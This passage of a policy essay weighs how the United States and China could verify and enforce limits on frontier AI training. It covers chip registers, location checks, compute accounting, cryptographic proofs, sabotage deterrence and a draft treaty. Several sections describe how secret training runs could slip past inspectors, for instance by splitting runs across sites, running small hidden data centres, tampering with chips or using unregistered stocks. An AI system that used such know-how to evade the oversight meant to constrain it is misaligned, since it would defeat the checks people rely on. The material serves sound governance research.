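| 100% of normal | 14 months | 7 months |
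| 75% | 28 months | 9 months |
| 50% | Never | 14 months |

The middle column shows how ChinaTalk could be right. The United States keeps its lead if China slows by as much, and neither government has to negotiate. The last column applies to a limit that American developers must not pass. In that case, China eventually reaches the same limit unless it stops completely, and nothing in the American policy would make it stop there.

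A follower might not slow down much. DeepSeek has developed its own efficient training methods, and Hindustan Times notes that more than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin. Some Chinese developers already want to stop copying. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to Chinese media, one reason was that copying Claude might help ByteDance catch up but would make Claude hard to surpass.

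Two common analogies imply different answers about whether China could overtake the leading country. Hindustan Times compares China to a water-skier, who can never overtake the boat. ChinaTalk compares it to a cyclist riding in the leader's slipstream. A cyclist who saves energy this way can later pass the leader. Epoch similarly observes that catching up makes it easier to take the lead later.

Qian thinks the fear of being overtaken is exaggerated. Of 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it cannot turn that into AI progress without advanced chips. She thinks neither talent nor electricity would change much during a slowdown.

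Her argument is strongest for a short pause, because chip supply can change during a long one. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented foreign chips provide a third of the computation China can use for frontier training, so China's supply depends heavily on how strictly Washington enforces its new rule. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, calls 2027 "a critical year" for showing whether Huawei's chips can sustain long training runs. If they can, a pause of several years would give China time to build its own supply.

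A lead also gives a country time only if its government is willing to use it. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would need to be before it could slow down, nobody had a clear answer. Anthropic has argued that a lead of 12 to 24 months is possible if the government stops distillation and the evasion of chip controls (Anthropic would benefit from both measures). According to Qian, even that lead might not feel like enough.

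Slowing down alone may therefore gain time without enforcing a limit. If the United States stopped completely and China kept its present pace, the estimates imply that China would catch up in about seven months, or nine if American developers stopped at a model they had not yet released. If Chinese developers depend on following American developers as much as ChinaTalk believes, catching up could take 13 or 14 months. Amodei thinks safety researchers could make good use of an extra year or two, and only the estimate of 13 or 14 months reaches the lower end of that range.

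## How a breach would be detected

A slowdown by both the United States and China could last longer than one by the United States alone, but neither country would want to continue without knowing that the other had slowed down too. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a technical paper on monitoring data centres, reports that when US Vice President JD Vance was asked about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he did not know, because China might not pause as well. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) quotes David Sacks as saying in September that with China "we don't have trust and we can't verify".

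Detection therefore matters even to a country that means to comply. Suppose Washington gives Beijing only a 20 per cent chance of keeping to a limit, and has monitoring that would catch 80 per cent of breaches and never raises a false alarm. If the monitoring finds nothing, Washington should now put the chance that Beijing is complying at

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 56 per cent.

That is above the 44 per cent a side needed to hold back in the earlier example. If the monitoring caught only half of all breaches, finding nothing would raise the figure to 33 per cent, and Washington would still cross. A complying country also gains if others can monitor it, because it can then show its innocence.

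Sacks is more accurate about today than about the next few years. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concluded that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative new technology, and could probably verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute report *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, were also hopeful but found that most methods needed years of research. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, still judged the technical tools unready, though he describes himself as a non-expert.

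### Claims that someone can check

Inspectors can check whether any training run in a data centre exceeded 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP last month, but not whether AI is "under human control". *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers published through the Safe AI Forum, examines how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that can be checked. It discusses three complementary approaches to verifying such claims: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Inspections and interviews fit most naturally under oversight, cryptographic evidence about a computation under proof, and monitoring through chips, networks and power supplies under infrastructure. Shih and colleagues caution that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing.

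| Evidence | What it can show | Who must cooperate | State of the methods in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales | How many chips exist and who first bought them | Chip makers and their governments | Companies keep sales records, but there is no international register |
| Location of chips | Whether chips are still where their owner says | Chip makers and owners | Site visits work, and simple remote checks may be about a year away |
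| Power use and imagery | That a large data centre exists, and its rough size | Nobody | Works for large sites |
| Inspections | How many chips a declared site has | The owner and the host government | Could start at once |
| Checks on computation | What the chips did | The owner, and usually the host government | Mostly prototypes and pilots |
| Reports by staff | Hidden projects, plans and research methods | Individual employees | Works, but unpredictably |

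### The size of what inspectors must find

At 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second per chip, 1,000 chips take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to complete a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP takes the same time on 100,000 chips. The table is based on the earlier price of about $31,000 a chip and an assumed power draw of 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of cooling and other equipment. The last column is based on the earlier assumption that the world has ten million suitable chips.

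| Limit, in FLOP | Chips for a 29-day run | Price of the chips | Power | Groups of this size the world's chips could form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 1,000 | $31 million | 1.4 megawatts | 10,000 |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 10,000 | $310 million | 14 megawatts | 1,000 |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 100,000 | $3.1 billion | 140 megawatts | 100 |

A high limit is easier to police because a breach is bigger, costs more and could happen in fewer places. Inspectors can also tolerate larger errors. Breaking the 10<sup>26</sup> limit in 29 days takes 1 per cent of the world's chips, so a register that has lost track of one chip in 1,000 is still accurate enough. Breaking the 10<sup>24</sup> limit in the same time takes only one chip in 10,000, so the same register would be far too inaccurate.

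A lower limit also produces more false alarms, because inspectors have more groups to check. If they wrongly suspect 1 per cent of those groups each month, they have one false alarm to investigate at the high limit and 100 at the low one.

The advantage of a high limit does not last. As training becomes more efficient, regulators have to lower the limit to keep blocking the same model, and a lower limit is harder to police. The limit that Scher and colleagues propose, 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, is already the hardest case in the table. They rely on tracking chips and checking how the chips are used.

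### Chip production and sales

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres. Few companies make advanced chips, whereas a hidden data centre could be almost anywhere, and several small ones can train a model together. A reliable count of the chips leaving each factory also gives inspectors a total to compare with the chips they find later.

Chip makers know who they sold their chips to, but not necessarily who has them now. Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* mentions reports that smuggled American chips may be helping Chinese developers.

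To close this gap, Aarne and Petrie propose an international register of chip factories, chips and data centres. Cameras and staff from each bloc of countries would watch production. The plan is for chips with a secure extra processor that reports how their owners use them and could also block forbidden computation. Inspectors would take a random sample of finished chips, perhaps one in 1,000, and examine them for tampering. If a manufacturer slips *n* altered chips into the supply, the chance that inspectors pick at least one is

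1 − 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>.

The chance that the sample includes at least one altered chip is 10 per cent if 100 chips have been altered, 63 per cent if 1,000 have, and almost 100 per cent if 10,000 have. Inspectors still have to recognise the alteration, and sampling cannot detect chips from an undeclared factory.

Some people see such a system as a "global panopticon". Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends a similar register, part of a proposed US-China deal called Plan A, by comparing it to American rules for drugs such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections, and the pills remain cheap. The comparison is fair regarding the burden on honest companies, but a company that diverts chips might have its government's help, which a pharmacy that diverts pills normally would not.

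The United States and Taiwan would not need China's agreement to share records of the chips their own companies make, but outsiders would need it to count the chips that Huawei makes in China.

### Where the chips are

An inspector can visit a site and count its chips, but remote checks would be less intrusive. Scher and Thiergart describe a check in which a chip answers messages from servers in known places, and the time it takes to reply limits how far away it can be. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server, since the signal has to travel both ways. This could show that a chip is outside China, but not which building it is in. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, since the network may just be busy.

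The method relies on a secret key inside each chip to identify it. Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better protection against tampering before a government could trust the answers.

A less demanding version might be ready soon. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) looks for checks that the United States could introduce within about a year. The checks would cover where exported chips are, whether the companies that buy or rent them are legitimate, and whether anyone uses them for prohibited purposes. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls, could carry out the checks itself or leave them to exporters and accredited auditors. Avellar and Grunewald designed the methods for export controls but think the methods could also help monitor an international agreement.

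The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in 2026, would require location tracking on exported advanced chips. Mondaq reports that the Senate's annual defence bill included a companion version. A law like this needs no treaty, because foreign buyers who want the chips have to accept the condition. It would do much less to track chips already abroad, and nothing to track chips that China makes for itself.

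If Washington blocks more chip sales to China, China will have less computing power, but American tracking rules will be able to reach a smaller share of it.

### Power use and imagery

The building is the easiest evidence to collect. A large data centre needs a power supply and cooling equipment, and commercial satellites can photograph both. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative*, an essay on the lessons of arms control, counts this visibility among the features that make AI training easier to monitor than biotechnology. The site for a 29-day training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would draw 140 megawatts, as much electricity as more than 100,000 American homes use. A 1.4-megawatt site would be much harder to spot.

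Electricity use also gives a rough ceiling on how much computation a site can do. At 1.4 kilowatts a chip, a one-gigawatt data centre could run about 700,000 chips, enough for roughly 2.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in 100 days. An outside government could conclude that the owner was *able* to break a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. But the chips might be used to answer customers' questions or analyse intelligence instead, and a satellite photograph would look much the same. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could reliably identify training from power use if a government was trying to hide it.

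A complete shutdown is easier to verify than a cap, because an idle data centre uses far less power than a busy one. David (in Somerville) thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably mean closing data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen, but until those tools exist, a verifiable pause would also stop a great deal of harmless work.

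### Inspections

Inspectors could start work as soon as governments let them in. They would count the chips at each declared site and install cameras to make sure none left. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors also interview laboratory staff, work alongside them and examine the equipment, and argues that a secret training run would then be very hard to hide.

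Inspectors can count chips, but without special tools they have to rely on records and interviews to find out what the chips are doing. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a person in the same room as a computer can learn almost nothing about what it is computing without such tools.

Governments already have some access to AI developers at home. In The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, the analyst Poe Zhao explains that Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms of companies that offer AI to the public in China. Chinese rules do not give independent evaluators a continuing role inside laboratories. Amodei has proposed such a role, but Zhao notes that American regulation does not require it either. Brundage et al. (2026) concluded that outsiders lacked reliable ways to judge developers' claims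 about safety and security. Neither the Chinese nor the American arrangements give the other country any access.

A government that is complying may still refuse inspectors because they could learn too much. In an example from War on the Rocks, inspectors who want to confirm that a run stayed below a limit might ask how many chips a site has, how busy they are and how they communicate with one another. The answers would also reveal how quickly the country could mobilise computing power and which sites did military work.

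The essay proposes designing monitoring to reveal only whether the rules are being followed, and letting the host government check what inspectors collected. According to the essay, nobody knows whether this would work against a determined state. Better AI makes it harder to limit what monitoring reveals, since an analyst with a powerful model could infer the timing of a laboratory's experiments from a series of brief compliance reports.

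### What the chips compute

The most direct evidence of a breach comes from checking what the chips computed. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of everything its chips do. Inspectors verify part of the register, for instance by re-running some of the declared work, and then check whether the unexplained chip-hours would be enough for a forbidden run.

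A site with 100,000 chips has about 69 million chip-hours in 29 days. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would use all of them, so inspectors could rule out such a run in that period by confirming that even a modest share had gone to other work. A run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would use 1 per cent, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99 per cent of the hours to rule it out. The 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP limit would also be harder to check over ten months, because a run of that size would need only a tenth of the site's capacity.

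Re-running work requires a data centre that both sides trust not to leak it, which would be hard to arrange. Another option is to limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data. Chips that train a model together constantly send one another large updates, while a finished model mostly sends out text. In Scher and Thiergart's example, 128 chips have fast links among themselves and a very slow link to everything else. They could run a finished model for customers but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the equipment but not to the code. The method would be weaker against reinforcement learning, in which a model generates large numbers of answers, much as it does for customers.

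Engineers are testing some of this equipment. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips that uses network taps to copy the data passing along a cable, and also re-runs the chips' work. Another company, Lucid Computing, operates a test site with Nvidia H100 servers, where a government-funded team attacks the monitoring and publishes the results, including failures. Because Amodo and Lucid are developing these products, the attackers' results will be better evidence than the companies' own confidence. A rack is also far smaller than a cluster of 100,000 chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes recording everything that enters or leaves a cluster from outside the chips, so that neither side has to trust a processor the other controls.

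Cryptography can let one party check another's computation without seeing its contents. As Lawfare explains, one party runs an agreed program on its private data and shows the other only the result, along with assurance that the right program ran on the right data. The idea also has support in China, where Dong, a Tsinghua University scholar, argues for outside checks in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*. Dong notes that cryptographers can already prove that something happened without revealing a model's parameters or data.

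The difficulty is that proving which model produced a reply takes a lot of chip time. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a prototype that produces such proofs, which Anthropic and its partners tested on a model with 400 billion parameters. Producing a reply with its proof took about 72 times as much chip time as producing the reply alone, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load. Checking a proof for 1,024 tokens took only about 17 seconds. If inspectors asked for proof of one random reply in 1,000, a company would need about 7 per cent more chip time, which it could bear.

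This would help with a capability threshold, because an evaluator could confirm that the model it had tested was the one the company was using. But FlashProve does not cover training. A valid proof of one computation also does not show what other chips were doing at the time, so inspectors would still need a complete list of the chips.

Some newer Nvidia chips also have "confidential computing", which can protect data while it is being processed and confirm which program is running. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers this usable today on a limited scale for work that is not very sensitive. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that existing chips might not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state, the relevant opponent here.

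### Reports by staff

An employee may know things that monitoring equipment does not record, such as why a project exists or whether its managers lied to an inspector. Scher and Thiergart think interviews and whistleblower programmes are likely to work and can verify many claims, from how a company trains its models to how many chips a factory makes. The United Nations' advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protection among the main ways to verify developers' claims, and adds that a company's own reports cannot replace outside checks.

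The more people work on a forbidden project, the more likely it is that one of them will report it. If each person had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, a project with 200 staff would have an 87 per cent chance of exposure that year, and a project with 20 staff would have an 18 per cent chance. But people who choose to work on a secret project probably share its aims, and a government can screen them and threaten them with prison, so the chance of a report could be much lower where a state runs the project.

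Companies are more exposed to whistleblowers. Many of their employees signed the open letter in July, although revealing an employer's secrets takes more courage. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want Congress to protect whistleblowers by law. They also describe a pending bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including those involving models used only internally. American employees would then know what their company had told the government and could report anything it left out.

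### What would still escape notice

Even a good system would miss some breaches, partly because developers can spread a training run over several sites. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may therefore have to monitor even fairly small data centres, which means more inspections and more owners who have to cooperate.

Research on more efficient training methods is even harder to detect, because it may need few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how inspectors might verify limits on this research, but the people doing it are probably the best source of evidence.

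Another gap is the stock of chips that companies and governments bought before any register existed. Aarne and Petrie accept that small quantities would stay outside the system. They think the system could still govern the most powerful models, which is reasonable if the limit is high. At 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, an unregistered stock of 1,000 chips would be enough for a breach. Old stocks become less of a problem as the chips wear out, provided nobody can secretly replace them.

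### What survives without consent

Governments can collect some evidence of a breach without their rival's consent. They can photograph construction sites, study their own companies' sales records, attach conditions to exports and talk to people who leave a foreign laboratory. Aarne and Petrie expect that intelligence agencies would search for violations even under an agreement. Together, these sources can reveal a large new data centre, often before it is finished, and roughly how many chips it could hold.

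They cannot usually show whether a run in that building stayed within the limit. To check that, inspectors need access to the site, to records that the owner cannot secretly alter, or to equipment on the owner's network. The strongest checks therefore depend most on coordination. Without coordination, a government can see that a rival is able to cross the limit but will seldom know whether the rival has done so, and may assume that it has.

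A limited monitoring agreement would be easier to get than a full inspection agreement. War on the Rocks considers a treaty that would only require the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance and let a joint body monitor them. Neither country would have to stop, and each would get some warning of the other's progress, which is useful if both expect to continue. But the country in the lead would have little reason to give that warning if it thought it could win a decisive advantage.

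Consent could make a large difference. Suppose three sources that need no consent each have an independent 10 per cent chance of exposing a breach, and three kinds of direct access each have an independent 50 per cent chance. All six together would catch 91 per cent of breaches, while the first three alone would catch 27 per cent. By the earlier inequality, the penalty would have to be about 1.1 times the gain from crossing the limit if all six were available, and almost four times the gain if only the first three were.

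## How a breach could be punished or stopped

Catching a country that has crossed the limit achieves little unless somebody stops or punishes it. Inside a country, police and courts do this. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, starts from the fact that no third party can do it between countries, so an agreement between them has to be self-enforcing. Barrett used two mathematical models, one in which countries decide whether to sign and one in which they deal with each other indefinitely. In both, agreements achieve little when many countries share the resource.

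### Why a coalition stays small

In a model with ten identical countries, each country that restrains itself loses 3.5 and gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 1. No country would do this alone, because it would have a net loss of 2.5. If several form a group and restrain themselves together, each member's benefit equals the number of members, and outsiders get the same benefit without restraining themselves.

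| Members | Each member nets | Each outsider gets | A member that left would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 | 0, because the other two would give up |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 0, because the other three would give up |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 4 |
| 10 | 6.5 | – | 9 |

A coalition of four holds together. If one member left, the remaining three would lose 0.5 each by continuing, so they would stop, and the one that left would get 0 instead of 0.5. But the coalition doesn't grow, because a fifth country gets 4 by staying out and would get only 1.5 by joining. In the terms of *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026), the coalition is internally stable, since no member gains by leaving, and externally stable, since no outsider gains by joining. The ten countries together get 26, compared with the 65 they would have got if all had taken part.

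The four stay together because they can credibly threaten to give up if one leaves. Ten members could not make that threat credible, because if one left, the other nine would still net 5.5 each by carrying on, and the departing member could count on them to do so. Barrett's model, in which countries deal with each other indefinitely, excludes such empty threats because countries would rather renegotiate than carry them out.

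*Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* reviews studies in which larger coalitions can form if the target is modest or if many members have little to contribute. That may be one reason so many governments without a frontier developer have backed calls to control AI.

An AI limit is harder because safety may be a weakest-link good, meaning one capable outsider can cancel the benefit. Suppose each of the ten countries gets the full benefit of 10 only if all hold back. Four countries that hold back alone now lose 3.5 each. If all ten believe in the danger, the full coalition can hold, because a country that left would swap a net gain of 6.5 for 0. But if one country thinks the danger is imaginary, it expects only a loss from holding back and stays out, and each of the other nine misses out on the 6.5. In the original example, four of the nine could have gone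 ahead without it.

The nine would lose a total of 58.5, so they could pay the sceptic 4 to join and still be much better off. Other countries might then claim to be sceptics too. The alternative is a penalty, which must exceed 3.5 plus whatever lead the outsider expects to gain. It must also work on a country that never accepted the limit.

### Resuming the race, or closing markets

Governments have five main ways to respond to a breach, in rising order of force.

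| Response | Who can use it | Who is vulnerable | Speed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End one's own restraint | Countries with frontier developers | A rival that prefers a joint halt to a race | Days to begin | The limit collapses |
| Cut trade or market access | Countries with large markets | Companies and states that need those markets | Months | Retaliation |
| Withhold chips and equipment | The few countries that supply them | Anyone without a supply of their own | Months to years | The target builds its own supply |
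| Block computation inside the chip | Whoever controls the chip's rules | Owners of those chips | Immediate, after years of preparation | One side breaks the lock |
| Sabotage or attack | States with strong cyber or military forces | Any project they can find and reach | Hours to weeks | War |

The simplest response to a breach is to end one's own restraint. The threat of this deters a rival that prefers mutual restraint to a race, but not one that expects to win the race or never believed in the danger. Carrying out the threat would also hurt countries other than the offender. If China crossed the limit and the United States resumed development in response, every country that had complied would face the danger again.

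A dispute over one training run could therefore end the whole agreement unless there is a milder response. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a country caught in a breach could temporarily accept more intrusive inspections to rebuild trust. They also point out that finding one secret data centre would make the other countries wonder how many more there were.

Trade penalties are easier to target. Wagman thinks perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be detectable enough, and penalties heavy enough, that complying is the better choice. The threat of losing foreign customers could deter a commercial developer. A military project has no customers to lose, and its government might expect that other countries wouldn't dare to keep sanctions in place once it had a decisive lead. Sanctions may also come too late, because governments may need months to agree on them and a training run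 can finish in 29 days.

Countries that impose sanctions lose trade too, which brings back the coalition problem. Suppose the offender gives in only if six of nine countries ban trade with it. Every country would like to be one of the three that keep trading. Negotiators can reduce this temptation by writing the penalty into the treaty, as they did with the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol.

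### Withholding chips and chip-making equipment

Export controls do not need the target's consent, and they can be powerful because so few companies supply advanced chips and the machines that make them. Scher and colleagues report that TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, two or three companies dominate the memory used with them, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits.

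The best evidence of what export controls can achieve comes from American restrictions on sales to China, although the United States uses them to protect its lead rather than to enforce a limit. The restrictions presumably help explain why the United States has 16 times as much computing power as China, but the best Chinese models are only six or seven months behind.

Some chips reach China illegally. Aarne and Petrie cite two press investigations from August 2024, one into smugglers and front companies and another that described Nvidia chip smuggling as an industry. Later reports suggested that smuggled chips were still helping Chinese developers. Estimates of how many chips are smuggled are uncertain.

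Renting may matter more, since ChinaTalk estimates that it provides a third of the computation China can use for frontier training. If the Commerce Department's new rule ended renting completely and Chinese developers found no replacement, a training run that would have taken 100 days would take 150. This would slow them considerably, but it would not keep them below a limit.

How much smuggling matters depends on the limit. A 29-day run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP needs 1,000 chips, which fit into 125 servers of eight chips each. A smuggling network could plausibly deliver that many. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP over the same period needs 12,500 such servers and 140 megawatts to run them.

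Withholding chips also does little against a developer that already has them. Suppose a holdout owns 100,000 chips, which wear out evenly over four years, and its suppliers cut it off today. After two years it still has 50,000, enough to complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 58 days. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability three-fold a year, it could by then take less than a week to train a model as capable as one that needs 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today. Withholding chips can therefore keep new countries from reaching the limit for years, but it cannot quickly stop those already at it.

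Controls on chip-making equipment take longer to work and last longer, because one factory can produce chips for many years. Scher and colleagues would therefore normally let members of an agreement sell each other chips, but would require American and Chinese approval for each equipment sale.

Export controls also give the target country a reason to make its own chips. If Huawei's chips prove good enough for long training runs, the United States will lose much of its power to punish China by withholding chips. It will have used that power to gain a commercial and military lead before there was any limit to enforce.

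### Restrictions built into the chips

A government could avoid part of this problem by selling chips that cannot carry out a forbidden run. Aarne and Petrie compare two kinds of agreement based on chips with a secure extra processor. Under a monitoring agreement, the processor only reports what the chip is doing, and governments respond to a breach by other means. Under a built-in agreement, the chip itself blocks certain work, such as training above a compute threshold unless the model passes safety checks. Changing the rules would require cryptographic signatures from all or most participating governments.

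Their model of two rival powers, described earlier, shows when either kind would hold. Continued cooperation is worth 1. Let *U* be the value of winning a race, *P* the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and *W* the chance that whoever breaks the agreement first would win. Losing and catastrophe both count as 0. Neither side gains by breaking the agreement if

*U* × (1 − *P*) × *W* < 1.

The earlier threshold of 74 per cent for *W* comes from setting *U* at 1.5 and *P* at 10 per cent. If *P* is above 1 − 1/*U*, which here is one third, the agreement is stable even if the side that breaks it is certain to win any race that doesn't end in catastrophe. (Aarne and Petrie give this cut-off as 1/*U*, or two thirds, but that does not follow from their inequality.)

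The two designs affect *W* differently. Under monitoring, each side still has unrestricted chips and can resume as soon as it detects a breach, so the cheat gains only a small head start. If that gave the cheat a 60 per cent chance of winning, cheating would be worth 0.81, less than the 1 from cooperating. With built-in rules, a country might secretly unlock its own chips while its rival's stayed locked. If its chance of winning rose to 85 per cent, cheating would be worth 1.15. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect a monitoring agreement would probably be more stable, as long as the monitoring works.

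An agreement without restrictions built into the chips could also collapse more suddenly. Once one side broke it, both could immediately use their many unrestricted chips for methods they had banned as too dangerous. With built-in restrictions, a country that wanted to leave openly would first have to make chips without them, which would give the others time to react.

Built-in rules are also better if a short breach could be decisive. Aarne and Petrie thought in April 2025 that with nearly instant monitoring, a cheat would have to gain its advantage within hours, which did not seem plausible to them. But the cheat would have until a government responded, and a government alerted within an hour may still argue for weeks about whether the alarm is genuine.

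Whoever controlled the chips' rules would have power over the chips' users. If the chips stopped working unless two of three governments renewed the rules, any two could refuse to sign until the third met their demands. If each chip needed its own licence, other countries could let the licences expire on chips that a country claimed to have "lost", but the licensing authority could also shut down an innocent user. One safeguard is to let each chip run on a licence from any of several major powers, so that it would stop working only if all of them refused to license it.

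None of this is ready. Scher and colleagues, drawing on a 2024 study that Aarne co-wrote, expect that restrictions able to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop, though weaker versions might take only months. Chips already in use would need to be modified or replaced.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A state could also threaten to wreck a rival's project before it is finished, which requires neither a treaty nor special chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that such threats could stop everyone from building superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time.

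*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state has reason to fear a rival's superintelligence whether or not the rival can control it. If the rival loses control, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it may be able to dominate everyone else. States will therefore disable a threatening project instead of waiting for it to succeed. Each state expects the others to do this, so none gains by starting such a project. The paper calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

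Responses could escalate in stages. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists cyberattacks, poisoning a model and, in extreme cases, destroying data centres or the chip supply chain. It gives three precedents: Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. In each case the attackers were either already at war with the target or far stronger than it, and neither is true of the United States and China.

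To see what the threat of sabotage requires, suppose superintelligence would be worth 100 to the country that builds it, the project costs 10, and successful sabotage destroys another 50 worth of equipment. The rival might not find the project in time, and its sabotage might fail.

| Chance of finding it | Chance that sabotage works | Project is stopped | Expected gain | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
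| 80% | 80% | 64% of the time | 36 | 42 |
| 50% | 80% | 40% | 60 | 30 |
| 80% | 40% | 32% | 68 | 26 |

The threat deters only in the first row, because the project is better hidden in the second and better defended in the third. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* therefore says that stability depends on whether each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it.

Smaller projects are easier to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with around 10,000 advanced chips, but are unsure about sites with 1,000. Sabotage may also come too late, because bombing a data centre does not destroy a finished model if its developer has copied the parameters elsewhere.

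Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry most that frontier projects could become very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage. Deterrence would then depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes, which they consider dangerously unstable. A government that saw its cyber options disappearing might also decide to use them while they still worked. If it had only missiles left, it would have to risk nuclear war over a training run that might turn out to be harmless, and its rival could reasonably doubt that it would take that risk.

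Governments would also struggle to decide what should trigger an attack. The start of a large training run does not show whether the result will be superintelligence. A government that acts at the first sign of danger will attack many ordinary projects, but if it waits for proof, it may be too late. A developer could also advance in steps so small that no single step seems to justify a war.

Agreeing on the trigger beforehand may be part of the answer. Wagman proposes that the United States and China agree on warning signs that would trigger a slowdown, such as a rapid rise in the research that AI does by itself or an unusual jump in computing. Each side could also learn from these signs what the other regards as threatening. Negotiating them would require coordination, so deterrence would then partly depend on it.

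Defenders of MAIM can also reply that governments may sabotage each other's projects whether or not anyone recommends it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests such a standoff may be the default. In that case, it would be safer for governments to make their threats predictable and keep military strikes as a last resort, as *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that mutual deterrence slows both sides down, whereas in a race each side tries to slow the other and speed itself up.

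Aarne and Petrie describe a version without bombing, in which each bloc could disable much of the other's AI computing power by withholding licences for its chips. They expect that this would rarely be necessary, because the ability to do it would give the weaker side enough leverage to negotiate. But both sides would have to install the mechanism in advance and accept that their rival could switch off much of their AI industry.

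### A draft treaty that allows force

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in November 2025 combines most of these tools. It would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and further training of existing models that uses more than 10<sup>23</sup>. Any run above 10<sup>22</sup> would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Within 120 days, members would have to register every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s and move it to a declared site. At a realistic but optimistic speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>.

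Every country could join, but the United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which they could later enlarge. Scher and colleagues expect that a deal between these two alone would fail within a couple of years, when the next country caught up.

The Council could order extra monitoring, make a member give up hardware or call for sanctions. It could also send inspectors to a suspected site, which the host would have to open within 24 hours. But it would act by consensus, so Washington and Beijing could each block a ruling against itself or an inspection of its own sites, while smaller members could not.

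Enforcement between the two leading powers would therefore rest mainly on "Protective Actions". A member with credible evidence that any country was trying to build superintelligence could sabotage the project, seize its chips or destroy its data centre. It would first have to try measures such as sanctions, unless time was short. It would also have to limit harm to civilians, publish its reasons and stop when the threat ended. It would not need the Council's permission, but the Council would review the action afterwards, and the United States and China could again veto any finding against themselves.

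The draft deals with the trigger problem by presuming that any unauthorised development beyond its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. This rule is clear, but its limit on computation is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that anyone could download in 2025, took about three times as much computation to train as the draft allows. A country that trained a similar model in defiance of the treaty could face an attack, though the draft also requires force to be necessary and proportionate.

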